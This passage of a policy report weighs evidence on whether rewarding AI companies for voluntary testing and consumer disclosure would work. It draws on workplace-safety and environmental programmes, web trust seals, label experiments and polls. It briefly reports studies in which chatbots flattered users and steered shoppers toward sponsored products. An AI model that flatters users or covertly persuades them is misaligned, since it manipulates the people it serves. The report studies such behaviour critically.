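The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the injury rates that workplaces reported with the rates that OSHA staff recorded on site visits (*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*, 2009). The two differed at 35% of the workplaces for which GAO had both. One workplace had reported a rate of zero when the real figure was 1.7. Some workers said that managers used the injury requirement to pressure them not to report injuries, so unreported injuries may account for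 part of the 50%.

Unsafe workplaces were also hard to remove from the programme. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. Five of the sites withdrew and OSHA put five on probation, but it left the status of 17 unchanged until their next scheduled review. Three people had died in separate accidents at one of those 17. Another site kept the highest status after inspectors found seven serious violations connected with a death. In 2007, 12% of members had three-year injury rates above their industry's average, including one with a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4.

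OSHA had reasons to be lenient. Its head office gave each region a target for new members, and the number of sites more than doubled between 2003 and 2008. An agency that counts members as a sign of success will be reluctant to expel them. Reviews also took up scarce staff time, since a first visit needed three to five people for about four days. GAO warned that the growing programme was drawing staff away from enforcement at other workplaces. An AI agency as small as CAISI could have the same problem if it had to certify companies as well as test models.

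OSHA never measured whether joining its voluntary programme made workers safer. It paid the polling company Gallup for a study, but only 34% of members completed the questionnaire, nobody checked their answers, and the study could not rule out other explanations for its results. OSHA officials told GAO that they needed no further evaluation because members' low injury rates were the best evidence that the programme worked.

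After GAO's report, OSHA's acting head ordered improvements in a memorandum, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009). OSHA revised the scheme again in June 2026. *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that members must now adopt seven core elements of a safety system. *OSHA Realigns VPP Core Elements* (EHS Today) mentions two new levels of membership, Elite and Emeritus. More levels will give companies more to aim for, but they won't show what membership achieves. Employees of existing members still help to review applications, and OSHA has called them "the backbone" of the scheme.

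The evidence for compulsory inspections is much stronger. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, *Science*, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no sign that companies lost jobs or sales.

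Nobody has run a trial like this on the voluntary scheme, so the two approaches can't be compared directly. Exempting a good workplace from inspection may do little harm, because few workplaces would get a random inspection in any given year. The California result shows that an agency can measure the effect of its inspections quite cheaply by choosing workplaces at random, and that an ordinary inspection can have an effect large enough to detect.

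### Certifying the company instead of the product

In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried an approach very similar to one some people now propose for AI. Software that works as a medical device, such as an app that interprets heart rhythms, changes too often for the slow reviews the agency designed for physical devices. Under its precertification pilot, the agency would assess whether a developer had a culture of quality and safety. Developers that passed could release lower-risk products with a shorter review or none, and would monitor how the products performed in use.

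The agency picked nine companies, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and the health technology company Verily. It ended the pilot in September 2022 without a working programme. In its final report, it said it had run into difficulties under its existing legal powers and would need new ones from Congress to make the approach work. It also had few suitable products on which to try the shorter review.

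The pilot therefore never tested its basic assumption that certified developers make safer software. A careful company can still make a dangerous product, particularly when the product has abilities its makers didn't expect, as AI models sometimes do. The pilot did show that an agency can't promise lighter review unless the law allows it, which matters for any executive branch that wants to make AI companies the same offer.

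The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987, also judges the whole organisation. Winners receive no money. Arbel cites an estimate that the award's benefits exceed its costs by about 820 to 1, mostly because companies improve their processes to win. The economists Albert Link and John Scott produced that figure in 2011 for NIST, which runs the award.

The estimate relied on a survey of organisations that had chosen to apply, and those with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. Respondents also had to judge for themselves what the programme was worth. Without a group of similar organisations that never applied, nobody can say how much of the benefit applicants would have gained anyway by hiring a consultant or copying a competitor.

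The ratio is so high partly because the award costs very little to run. Even if 99% of the benefits would have happened without it, the remaining 1% would be worth about eight times the cost. A cheap award may therefore be worth having even if it rarely changes anything, and the same could be true of Arbel's proposed medal for AI safety. But the ratio does not measure safety benefits, since the award is for good management. Tax credits and liability protection also cost far more, so it would be a mistake to expect comparable returns from them.

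### What the better programmes had in common

The best-regarded programme in this literature is the nuclear industry's. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox, drawing on a detailed study by Joseph Rees, describe the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute has twice shown its findings about a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Every operator knew that a bad review could lead to a shutdown.

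The table sorts the programmes by the features that might explain their results.

| Programme | Who checked | Penalty for lapses | Regulator in the background | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Nobody, but release data were public | None | Weak | Disputed; small at best |
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Companies themselves | Expulsion, never used | Weak | No less pollution; fewer accidents |
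| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Little changed | Weak | No detectable further gain |
| Nuclear institute | Industry inspectors | Referral to the regulator | Strong | Rees judged it highly successful |
| EPA audit policy | The regulator | Ordinary fines | Strong | Better compliance, mainly at sites with clean records |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | OSHA and members' staff | Removal, seldom used | Moderate | Nobody measured it |
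| FDA pilot | The regulator | None | Strong | Ended without a working programme |

The two programmes with good evidence of success both had a regulator that could punish companies under existing law. By cooperating, companies could get gentler treatment from a regulator that would deal with them anyway. The Voluntary Protection Programs also had such a regulator, but it seldom acted against members that fell short, and nobody knows what the programme achieved.

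Outside checking on its own has a weaker record. Responsible Care added outside checks in 2005 without a stronger regulator or measurable targets, and they had no detectable effect. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a 2008 paper by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides, pooled earlier studies covering more than 30,000 companies and found that participants overall improved no more than non-participants.

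In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King draws a similar list of features from the research. Effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaign groups, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have a forum for changing the rules. The 2007 review in *Resources*, the magazine of the institute Resources for the Future, covers American, European and Japanese programmes and concludes that it is hard to argue for voluntary programmes where a government wants major changes in behaviour.

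These comparisons are only suggestive, because the table has just seven rows and its strong programmes differ from the weak ones in other ways too. For example, there were few nuclear operators, and they hardly competed with each other because the government regulated their business. They could share what they knew about safety without helping a rival, which AI companies can't do so easily. Still, the evidence suggests that publicity, pledges or a certificate won't change companies much by themselves.

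### Why AI would be harder to evaluate

King and Lenox compared thousands of factories, but only about a dozen companies develop frontier models. If a government offered a reward and eight of them accepted, no statistical method could reliably separate the effect of the reward from other differences between the companies. With so few companies, though, officials can examine each one closely, as the nuclear institute does with its plants.

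Time is a bigger obstacle. The 33/50 programme ended in 1995, the first of the evaluations above appeared in 1999, and economists were still arguing over the programme in 2012. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in 13 months. OSHA re-examines the workplaces it rates highest every three to five years, and an AI developer on that schedule would replace its main model several times between visits. Any programme for AI would have to produce evidence within months and certify a particular version of a model for a limited period.

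The most important difference is that AI has no agreed measure of harm. Economists could test 33/50 and Responsible Care only because a separate law made nearly every large factory report its toxic releases, whether or not it had joined a voluntary programme. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable public record exists for AI. California's incident reports cover only the most serious events, and the meaning of test scores changes as models improve.

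A government that wants to know whether its incentives work should first require all companies to report incidents, whether or not they join the programme. It should not base rewards on the number of incidents, because that would give companies a reason to hide them.

Random selection could partly make up for the shortage of companies to compare. Frontier developers release many models and updates each year, and a testing agency can't examine all of them thoroughly. If there were 40 releases, it could pick 20 at random for a full examination before launch, give the rest a basic one, and count the serious flaws that outside researchers found in each group over the next three months. With so few releases, the comparison would detect only a large effect, and the agency would have to exclude any model too dangerous to assign at random. Even so, it would learn more in a year than OSHA learned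 from its voluntary scheme in 25 years.

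## Whether explanations help consumers

The proposal's second condition, that companies explain their AI to the people who use it, is easier to study than a testing programme. Researchers can show an explanation to half of a few hundred volunteers and compare them with the other half. In most of these experiments, labels and seals make people trust a product more. There is much less evidence that they help people judge which products deserve trust, and a seal that raises trust in a bad chatbot does harm.

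### What a company could explain, and where

Someone who uses a chatbot might want to know what it is for, how it was tested, which parts of their conversations it keeps, what it often gets wrong and where to complain. Companies can tell them in four main ways.

| Form | What it can hold | Who is likely to read it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Test methods, results and limits in full | Specialists, journalists | Too long and technical for most users |
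| Short label | A few ratings or figures in a fixed layout | Shoppers comparing products | Leaves out the reasons for a rating |
| Notice in the product | One warning at the moment it matters | Someone about to act on an answer | Users learn to ignore it |
| Certified seal | The fact that the product passed | Almost anyone | Covers only what the certifier checked |

Different kinds of information suit different formats. Users can look up the rules on stored data in a settings page, but a warning about medicines is most useful directly under an answer about medicines. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked AI labels because the labels let people without technical training learn something quickly, but some worried that the figures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

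### One test result, rewritten for a patient

Suppose a system card contains this invented but typical line: "Accuracy on a 1,000-item, single-turn drug-interaction benchmark was 96.0% (95% CI 94.6–97.0), with 88.0% recall on the 200 severe interactions." A company could turn it into a notice under every answer about medicines: "This chatbot gets about 4 in 100 questions about medicines wrong. Check with a pharmacist."

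The notice is clear and accurate, but it leaves out the most important number, the chatbot's 12% error rate on dangerous combinations. The chatbot missed 24 of these 200 combinations and got 16 of the other 800 questions wrong, or 2%. The overall average of 4% therefore understates the risk of a missed danger. A man who asks whether he can take a painkiller with his blood-pressure tablets needs the 12% figure, because a missed danger could injure him.

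A better notice might be: "In an August test, this chatbot missed 1 in 8 dangerous combinations of medicines. Ask a pharmacist before you mix them." It omits the margin of error, which hardly matters to a patient. A more important omission is that the testers asked one clearly worded question at a time. A real patient may misspell a drug's name or forget to mention a third tablet, so the chatbot could do worse at home than in the test. The notice also doesn't compare the chatbot with a web search, and the company may have changed the model since August.

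Whoever writes the notice has to choose one of several numbers, and a company will be tempted to choose the 4%. A government that rewards such notices should therefore decide in advance which number they must contain. For medicines, it would be the share of dangerous cases the chatbot missed.

### Silence gets the benefit of the doubt

In theory, customers should assume the worst about a company that publishes nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and can either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player then guesses the number. The guesser earns more when the guess is close, while the first player earns more when it is high.

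Suppose the players with a 1 or a 2 both stay silent, so the average hidden number is 1.5. A guesser who treats silence as no information guesses 3, the average of all five numbers. That guess is 1.5 too high on average, which benefits the silent players.

In the experiment, players revealed good numbers and hid bad ones. On average they predicted the guessers' responses accurately, so they had good reason to hide bad numbers. Many guessers were not sceptical enough when players stayed silent, unless they got repeated feedback. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, because they may never learn that the advice they followed was poor. A VoxEU column on this research recommended that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

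People seem to make a similar mistake about AI products. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German-speaking adults pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness and some without. Participants trusted green products most and red ones least, and said they would pay more for a better colour. They rated products without a label about the same as yellow ones.

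A company that expected a red label would therefore do better to stay out of a voluntary scheme. The study had only 100 participants, 71 of them men, but its result agrees with an earlier study by Pfeuffer and with the number game. The colours also had more effect on people who knew more about AI, so a label may be least useful to people who know little about AI and need the most help.

### Seals raise trust whether or not a product deserves it

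Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 adults who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as screening job applications, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then read about a real Swiss certification label for digital services and rated the same systems again, this time as certified. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes use and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes one.

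Everyone in the survey saw the label, so some may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers also interviewed 12 other people. Eleven understood the label's security criterion as its designers intended, but only two understood "fair user interaction", which covers such matters as equal treatment and price discrimination. Several wanted to know how often an AI system was right, which the label doesn't cover, and some feared that without such figures the label could lead to "blind trust".

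de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the first problem by randomly choosing who saw a label. In three experiments, participants imagined using invented AI systems, including one called MyJob that decides whom to invite to a job interview. A label raised trust in the system's competence by almost 1 point on a seven-point scale among 128 people, and by about 2 points or more among 232. Those two samples came from social media and direct messages and consisted mostly of young people in Germany. The third, of 846 people, roughly matched the British population, and there the gain was 0.8 points. That is probably the best of the three estimates.

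A label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain label did, although neither contained any information about how well MyJob, a fictional system, judged applicants. The experiments can therefore show only that labels communicate a claim of trustworthiness, since a worthless certificate with the same design would have raised trust just as much. The researchers nonetheless call labels an effective way to communicate trustworthiness.

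The largest experiment also measured how a label affects competitors. Each participant rated two systems and was told when a system had no certificate.

| System | Trust in its competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|
| With the label | 5.06 | 4.04 |
| Same system without the label | 4.27 | 3.40 |
| Another system without the label, rated by people who also saw a labelled one | 3.92 | 3.03 |
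| That other system, rated by people who saw no label | 4.21 | 3.32 |

People trusted an uncertified system about 0.3 points less when they also saw a certified one. This is good news for a voluntary programme, because companies that stay out would lose some trust. But this loss of trust may depend on telling people that a product has no certificate, since participants in Pfeuffer's study gave unlabelled products a middling rating.

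*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier research on an "implied truth effect", in which people believe items without a warning more when other items carry one. Most of this research concerns online content, not products. If the effect also applies to chatbots, a company that joined a programme and admitted its chatbot's errors about medicines could lose customers to a rival that published nothing. A government would then be rewarding certified companies for their seals while those that disclosed failures lost business. It could avoid this by requiring companies to display the seal together with a list of known failures.

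### Warnings that people notice but don't act on

Chatbots often flatter users by agreeing with them, and a company could warn people about this. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested such warnings on 2,610 people. Some saw no label, and others saw a plain notice that they were dealing with AI, a disclosure of the flattery, or a disclosure of its effects.

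The plain notice made no detectable difference. The two stronger labels made people see the AI as less objective and a little less likely to return to it, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. Even the largest change, a drop in moral trust, was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. At that size, a person who had seen the label would trust the AI less than a person who had seen none about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

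Shopping chatbots raise a similar problem. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments, with 2,012 participants and five leading models, in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. A "Sponsored" label did not help shoppers recognise the persuasion. The researchers suspect that people saw the label but thought it described the product rather than the chatbot's arguments. Participants received a much fuller explanation after the experiment.

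This suggests that a notice should describe what the AI is doing to the user. The experiment on flattery shows that even such a notice may not be enough, so a company that can make its chatbot flatter people less should do that before it writes a warning. A plain notice that a system is AI, like the one Texas requires of its government agencies, at least lets people know what they are dealing with, but it should not be expected to protect them from bad advice.

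### The cost of admitting to using AI

The proposal also asks companies to explain how they themselves use AI, which can lower people's trust in them. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested how people react when someone admits to having used AI for a task. Trust fell consistently across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The drop was 16% to 20% in the cases the university highlights, which include a professor who used AI for grading.

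A company that says its staff write customer emails with AI should probably expect to lose some trust. A company that explains what its chatbot gets wrong is in a different position, because its customers already know they are using AI. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further when someone else exposes the use of AI, so not disclosing it is risky. They don't know whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

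Experiments on news find smaller effects. A British survey experiment, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), found that an AI label made people think a text was less accurate but had little effect on other judgements. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a press photograph or an AI image, and some of the images were labelled. Demand for the outlet's newsletter barely changed, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture came from. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that not every AI disclosure in news reduces trust, but readers' wish for transparency can conflict with their trust in the article.

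A reward could therefore make up for the trust a company loses by being open about its use of AI. Rewarding companies for certificates would be harder to justify, because certificates seem to bring in customers without government help.

### What happens outside the laboratory

Volunteers in an experiment look at a label because a researcher shows it to them, but ordinary users often don't look at all. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network. According to the law professor Jeff Sovern, they were undergraduates in a communications class. About 74% skipped the privacy policy, and the others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, although it would have taken about 30 minutes to read. About 98% missed clauses in the terms of service that let the network share data with the National Security Agency and employers, and that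 took the user's first-born child as payment.

Students may be unusually careless about social networks, but few adults will read a system card that runs to hundreds of pages. This evidence counts against giving consumers long documents, but it doesn't show that people would ignore a one-sentence explanation under an AI's answer they are about to act on.

Apple tried a shorter format in December 2020, when it began requiring privacy labels in its app store. Developers fill in the labels themselves. Within weeks, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler found apps that sent data to tracking companies even though they were labeled as collecting none. Google introduced similar labels for Android apps in 2022. In 2023, the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels on 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. Short, standard labels are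 easier to read than privacy policies, but when nobody checks them, they can also mislead consumers more easily.

### The seal on untrustworthy websites

The best field evidence on seals comes from the early internet. TRUSTe, a private organisation, certified websites' privacy practices and let them display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites certified by TRUSTe with uncertified ones, using a sample of roughly half a million of the most popular websites.

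Edelman needed a measure of trustworthiness that did not come from the sites or from TRUSTe, so he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor's software automatically visited websites, gave each one a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each program the site offered on a virtual computer to check for spyware.

Edelman found that 50 of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. A seal helps consumers only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one, but untrustworthy sites were more likely to have this one. About 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

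TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own descriptions of their practices, and the sites paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its early members were trustworthy. None of the 28 sites certified as of January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but about 3.4% of the 1,554 certified as of January 2006 did. This is below the 5.4% for popular sites because it covers all of TRUSTe's members. Edelman's explanation is that good companies gave the seal its reputation and worse ones then paid for the seal to benefit from that reputation.

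TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Even if both claims are true, the seal could still mislead people, because the worst sites may have had the most to gain from it and may have remained worse than average after their changes. SiteAdvisor also tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict, so some sites deserved their seals under the rules. Consumers seem to have taken the seal as a sign of general honesty. Customers could misread a chatbot's cyber test in the same way.

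A rival seal from BBBOnLine did better. It demanded more of applicants, including membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record on complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy, about 1%, although with so few sites that could be luck. The process was slow, few sites joined, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants. Edelman doubted that such a careful process could work for the whole web, but it could work for the dozen or so companies that build frontier models.

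In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual re-checks of member sites more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. Regulators took years to act, and the $200,000 TRUSTe agreed to pay was small for a company that had sold its seal to well over a thousand sites.

### Three ways an explanation could matter

An explanation can help consumers even if most never read it, so the fact that 98% of students missed the clause about their children shouldn't be the only basis for judging the idea.

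Explanations might change which products consumers choose. Label experiments give this some support, because people say they would trust, use and pay more for certified products, but nearly all of these experiments measured intentions towards invented products. In the studies closest to real behaviour, people skip long documents, and warnings barely change whether they follow advice. The evidence is weakest on whether explanations help consumers decide when not to rely on an answer, which is where they need help most.

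Journalists, business buyers and officials might use the information on consumers' behalf. Fowler and Mozilla caught misleading privacy labels because the labels made claims that outsiders could check. Reporters at Transformer also noticed that recent system cards listed no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. Business buyers already get fuller information than consumers do, and *Bridging the Communication Gap* found that interviewees thought labels mainly benefit decision-makers who aren't experts. A manager who chooses a chatbot for 5,000 employees can protect all of them by reading one page. This route doesn't depend on millions of people changing their habits, but the evidence for it consists of examples, not measurements.

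A published promise also gives officials something to enforce. Edelman describes how TRUSTe investigated complaints about Gratis Internet in 2004 and cleared the company. New York's attorney general later found that it had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, although its privacy policy had promised not to.

Finally, companies might improve a product before they have to publish an embarrassing fact about it. American food makers had to print the trans fat content of their products from 2006, and many changed their recipes. Government scientists found that trans fat levels in the blood of white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. The label probably wasn't the only cause, because New York City also banned most trans fats in restaurants and the press covered the health risks widely. Still, the fall was much larger than one would expect if only shoppers who read the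 labels had benefited.

This third route seems the most promising for AI, but the trans fat label had features that a voluntary AI notice may lack. It was compulsory, so a company could not hide a bad number by declining to take part. It contained one figure, which any laboratory could check and manufacturers knew how to lower. Developers could probably reduce missed drug interactions too, but they can't fix every weakness on demand, and nobody has studied whether they improve models because a consumer notice is coming. The closest claim about websites is TRUSTe's statement that every site it certified had to change something, but TRUSTe was not a neutral judge, and the changes could have been to the wording of a site's policy.

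### What a reward should require

A government could ask for proof that people understand a notice before paying for it. Asking people whether they found it clear isn't enough, since people in the label studies trusted certificates that contained almost no information. A better test would show 300 people the notice for a reliable chatbot and another 300 the notice for an unreliable one, then ask everyone whether they would mix two medicines if the chatbot said it was safe. If 50% of the first group and 20% of the second would do so, the notices help people tell the chatbots apart, but if the figure is 40% in both groups, they don't. Such a survey would cost very little compared with a tax credit.

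The notice should also have a fixed format, with the same few items in the same order, including the rate of the most harmful mistakes, the version tested and the date. A company that has not tested its chatbot on medicines would have to print "not tested" in that space, so customers would not have to infer this from a missing figure.

An outside tester should supply the figures, because self-reported labels have a poor record in app stores and on websites. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for careless certificates and having regulators publish complaints about certified sites, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. Publishing the number of complaints about each chatbot would cost little, but officials would have to adjust for the number of users, because popular chatbots would get more complaints.

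The penalty for false statements should exceed the benefit of making them. Deception law already applies to them, but it works slowly. A company that knowingly published a false figure could have to repay the full reward and lose its eligibility for several years.

### When disclosure becomes advertising

Critics can object that companies will turn any explanation into marketing, and the evidence partly supports them. In Pfeuffer's experiment, a short advertising slogan had no effect on trust in a product, while a green label raised it substantially. This was only one study, of fictional fridges and voice assistants, but it implies that an official label is worth more to a company than its own advertising. Companies can also measure what a seal earns them by showing it to only some visitors, as Edelman points out, and hundreds of companies renewed the TRUSTe seal every year.

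Some of this marketing would be useful. If a developer advertises that its chatbot misses 1 in 20 dangerous drug combinations while its rival's misses 1 in 8, and an outside laboratory measured both, the advertisement helps customers and gives the rival a reason to improve. Marketing becomes a problem when a company can advertise the certificate without the result, or use a certificate for one ability to sell another. To prevent this, the government could own the seal and license it only for use beside the required figures. A developer whose model had passed a cyber test could then mention the test to its business customers, but could not print the seal next to a claim about health advice.

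## What voters and vendors say

Rewards for AI companies would need the support of the companies and of voters, who would pay for tax credits or give up some of their right to sue. Pollsters have asked Americans a great deal about testing AI but almost nothing about rewarding companies for it. The most detailed study of companies' views covers small firms that sell AI to local governments, not frontier developers.

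### Required or voluntary review

On 10 and 11 June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two ways of reviewing advanced AI models. Under voluntary review, companies "could choose to let the federal government test" their models before release. Under required review, they would have to submit them. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred required review by 65% to 22%, though only 50% of voters under 35 chose it. In its full questionnaire, *AI Toplines* (2026), 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose required review.

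The institute, which TIME says advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, wrote the questions itself. It recruited people from online panels that anyone can join and weighted their answers to match the electorate. The stated margin of error, 4.2 points, does not cover any difference in views between people who join survey panels and people who don't. In 2023 the institute paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and says the results were close. That is reassuring about the sample, but it doesn't show whether the wording affected the answers, because YouGov used the same wording.

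Support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on which of eight wordings the institute used. Five of the wordings follow.

| What voters considered | For more oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of advanced models by government experts | 59% | 23% |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A review like the one for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
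| A law requiring companies to test for safety before release | 71% | 13% |
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

The guardrails question, which got 78% support, mentioned bioweapons and AI that evades human control, and the alternative was to hold users solely responsible for illegal activity. The question that got 59% support described how the government "has been working with" AI companies to test their models, then gave critics' argument that this could give officials too much influence.

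The institute concludes that the same majority prefers binding oversight however the question is worded. But the 59% question was about CAISI's testing programme, which is voluntary. Some people may have had compulsory tests in mind, since the question ended by asking about "government safety testing" in general. Most likely, though, many voters approve of the existing programme and would like a compulsory one even more.

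The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), polled 750 Republican voters in May and found that 71% favored independent testing "required by law", 17% favored voluntary testing and 12% favored no testing standards. However, the voluntary option was for companies to test "their own systems", so the poll had no option for Republicans who wanted outsiders to test models by agreement, as CAISI does.

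Reuters and Ipsos polled voters on AI regulation in the six days ending 5 October, just after the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation. Even after the Accord, most voters evidently did not think companies could be left to regulate themselves.

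### Publishing results and choosing testers

The strongest support for openness comes from a poll of 1,690 adults that the polling company Verasight ran at its own expense on 18 and 19 June. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported making AI companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. The same share supported independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system.

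Most of the gap between Verasight's 89% and the AI Policy Institute's 71% for compulsory safety tests may come from how the two pollsters treated people without an opinion. Verasight's results include only answers for or against, while 16% of the institute's respondents said they were not sure. Without those people, the institute's figure would be 85%.

Support for publishing test results is also different from support for explanations consumers can understand. A company could satisfy Verasight's wording by publishing a 200-page system card. None of these pollsters asked whether people wanted to know things like how often a chatbot misses a dangerous combination of medicines.

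Verasight also asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of those surveyed, 43% thought these mainly served the companies, 9% thought they mainly protected the public, and 15% thought they did both equally. The other 33% said they didn't know enough to judge. People would probably be suspicious of a reward scheme too if companies helped write its conditions, so a government should publish who proposed each one.

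Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% of adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies. Respondents could choose more than one tester. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to lead in AI.

Gallup's respondents treated government rules and voluntary industry rules as compatible. When they could support several approaches, 54% wanted the government to make rules for AI companies, 53% wanted the companies to agree on shared rules, and only 16% wanted each company to write its own. When the AI Policy Institute made people choose, 62% chose government-led standards and 24% chose company-led ones, but that format doesn't show how many would accept both.

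Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, also found that more people trust independent experts to govern AI than trust technology companies or the federal government. In its national survey of 2,036 people in August and September 2025, the shares were 56%, 50% and 35% respectively (*Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action*, 2025). Yet Verasight found that 49% would give the government the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, while only 16% would give it to the companies. People may distrust the federal government in general but still want someone other than the developer to settle a dispute.

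### What polls leave out about rewards

No pollster seems to have asked Americans directly whether the government should reward companies that accept testing. The closest is a Fathom poll about a voluntary scheme that uses independent verification organisations, the government-approved auditors that SB 813 also uses. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% had a positive impression of the idea and 17% a negative one.

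That result is weak evidence of support for rewards. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says companies would opt in to earn "a trusted signal" and "legal clarity", but Fathom's summary of the poll doesn't say whether respondents heard about any legal benefit. People who like the idea of expert checks might turn against it if they learned that a checked company would be harder to sue. Fathom also had an interest in the answer, because it hoped to become a certifier under the first version of SB 813, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

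Voters' preference for required review over voluntary review doesn't show that they oppose rewards. Suppose two voters both want a law requiring review. The first would accept rewards as second best and thinks unpaid volunteering is useless. The second would rather have unpaid volunteering than give public money to AI companies. If a pollster offers only required and voluntary review, both choose required review, although they disagree about rewards.

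The AI Policy Institute's questions on data centres show that voters' answers can depend heavily on the alternative they are offered. When the alternative was data centres with no special rules for AI, 57% of voters wanted to ban new ones from their community, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. Similarly, voters who reject voluntary review might accept it if companies had to meet strict conditions to earn a reward.

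A law can require some testing and reward companies that accept more. For example, Congress could require every frontier developer to accept a week of testing and give a tax credit to those that accept a month. A voter who wants compulsory tests could therefore support the credit too.

Voters may dislike rewards, however. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Many may not see why they should pay companies to do what they think the companies already owe them.

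Protection from lawsuits might be the least popular reward. In early 2026 Fathom asked people to rate principles for a good future with AI, then told them about costs such as higher taxes or more legal risk for companies, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that people still supported holding companies accountable after hearing about these costs. If people want accountability even when it exposes companies to lawsuits, they may not want to give it up in exchange for testing.

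People seem more willing to accept delay. A Quinnipiac University poll, covered in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and the Egyptian news site El Balad reports that 86% were in favour. But Fathom found people split on whether companies should verify that products are safe for children before launch, or launch sooner and monitor them. Some people who support testing in general may not support delaying a particular product for it.

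A pollster could measure opinion on rewards with three random groups of 1,000 people. The first would hear about voluntary testing with no reward, the second about the same testing with a tax credit and its cost, and the third about the same testing with protection from lawsuits and its effect on injured people. Each person would then say whether they supported the scheme they heard about. With groups of that size, a difference of more than about 4 percentage points between two groups would probably not be due to chance.

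### What vendors write when they describe themselves

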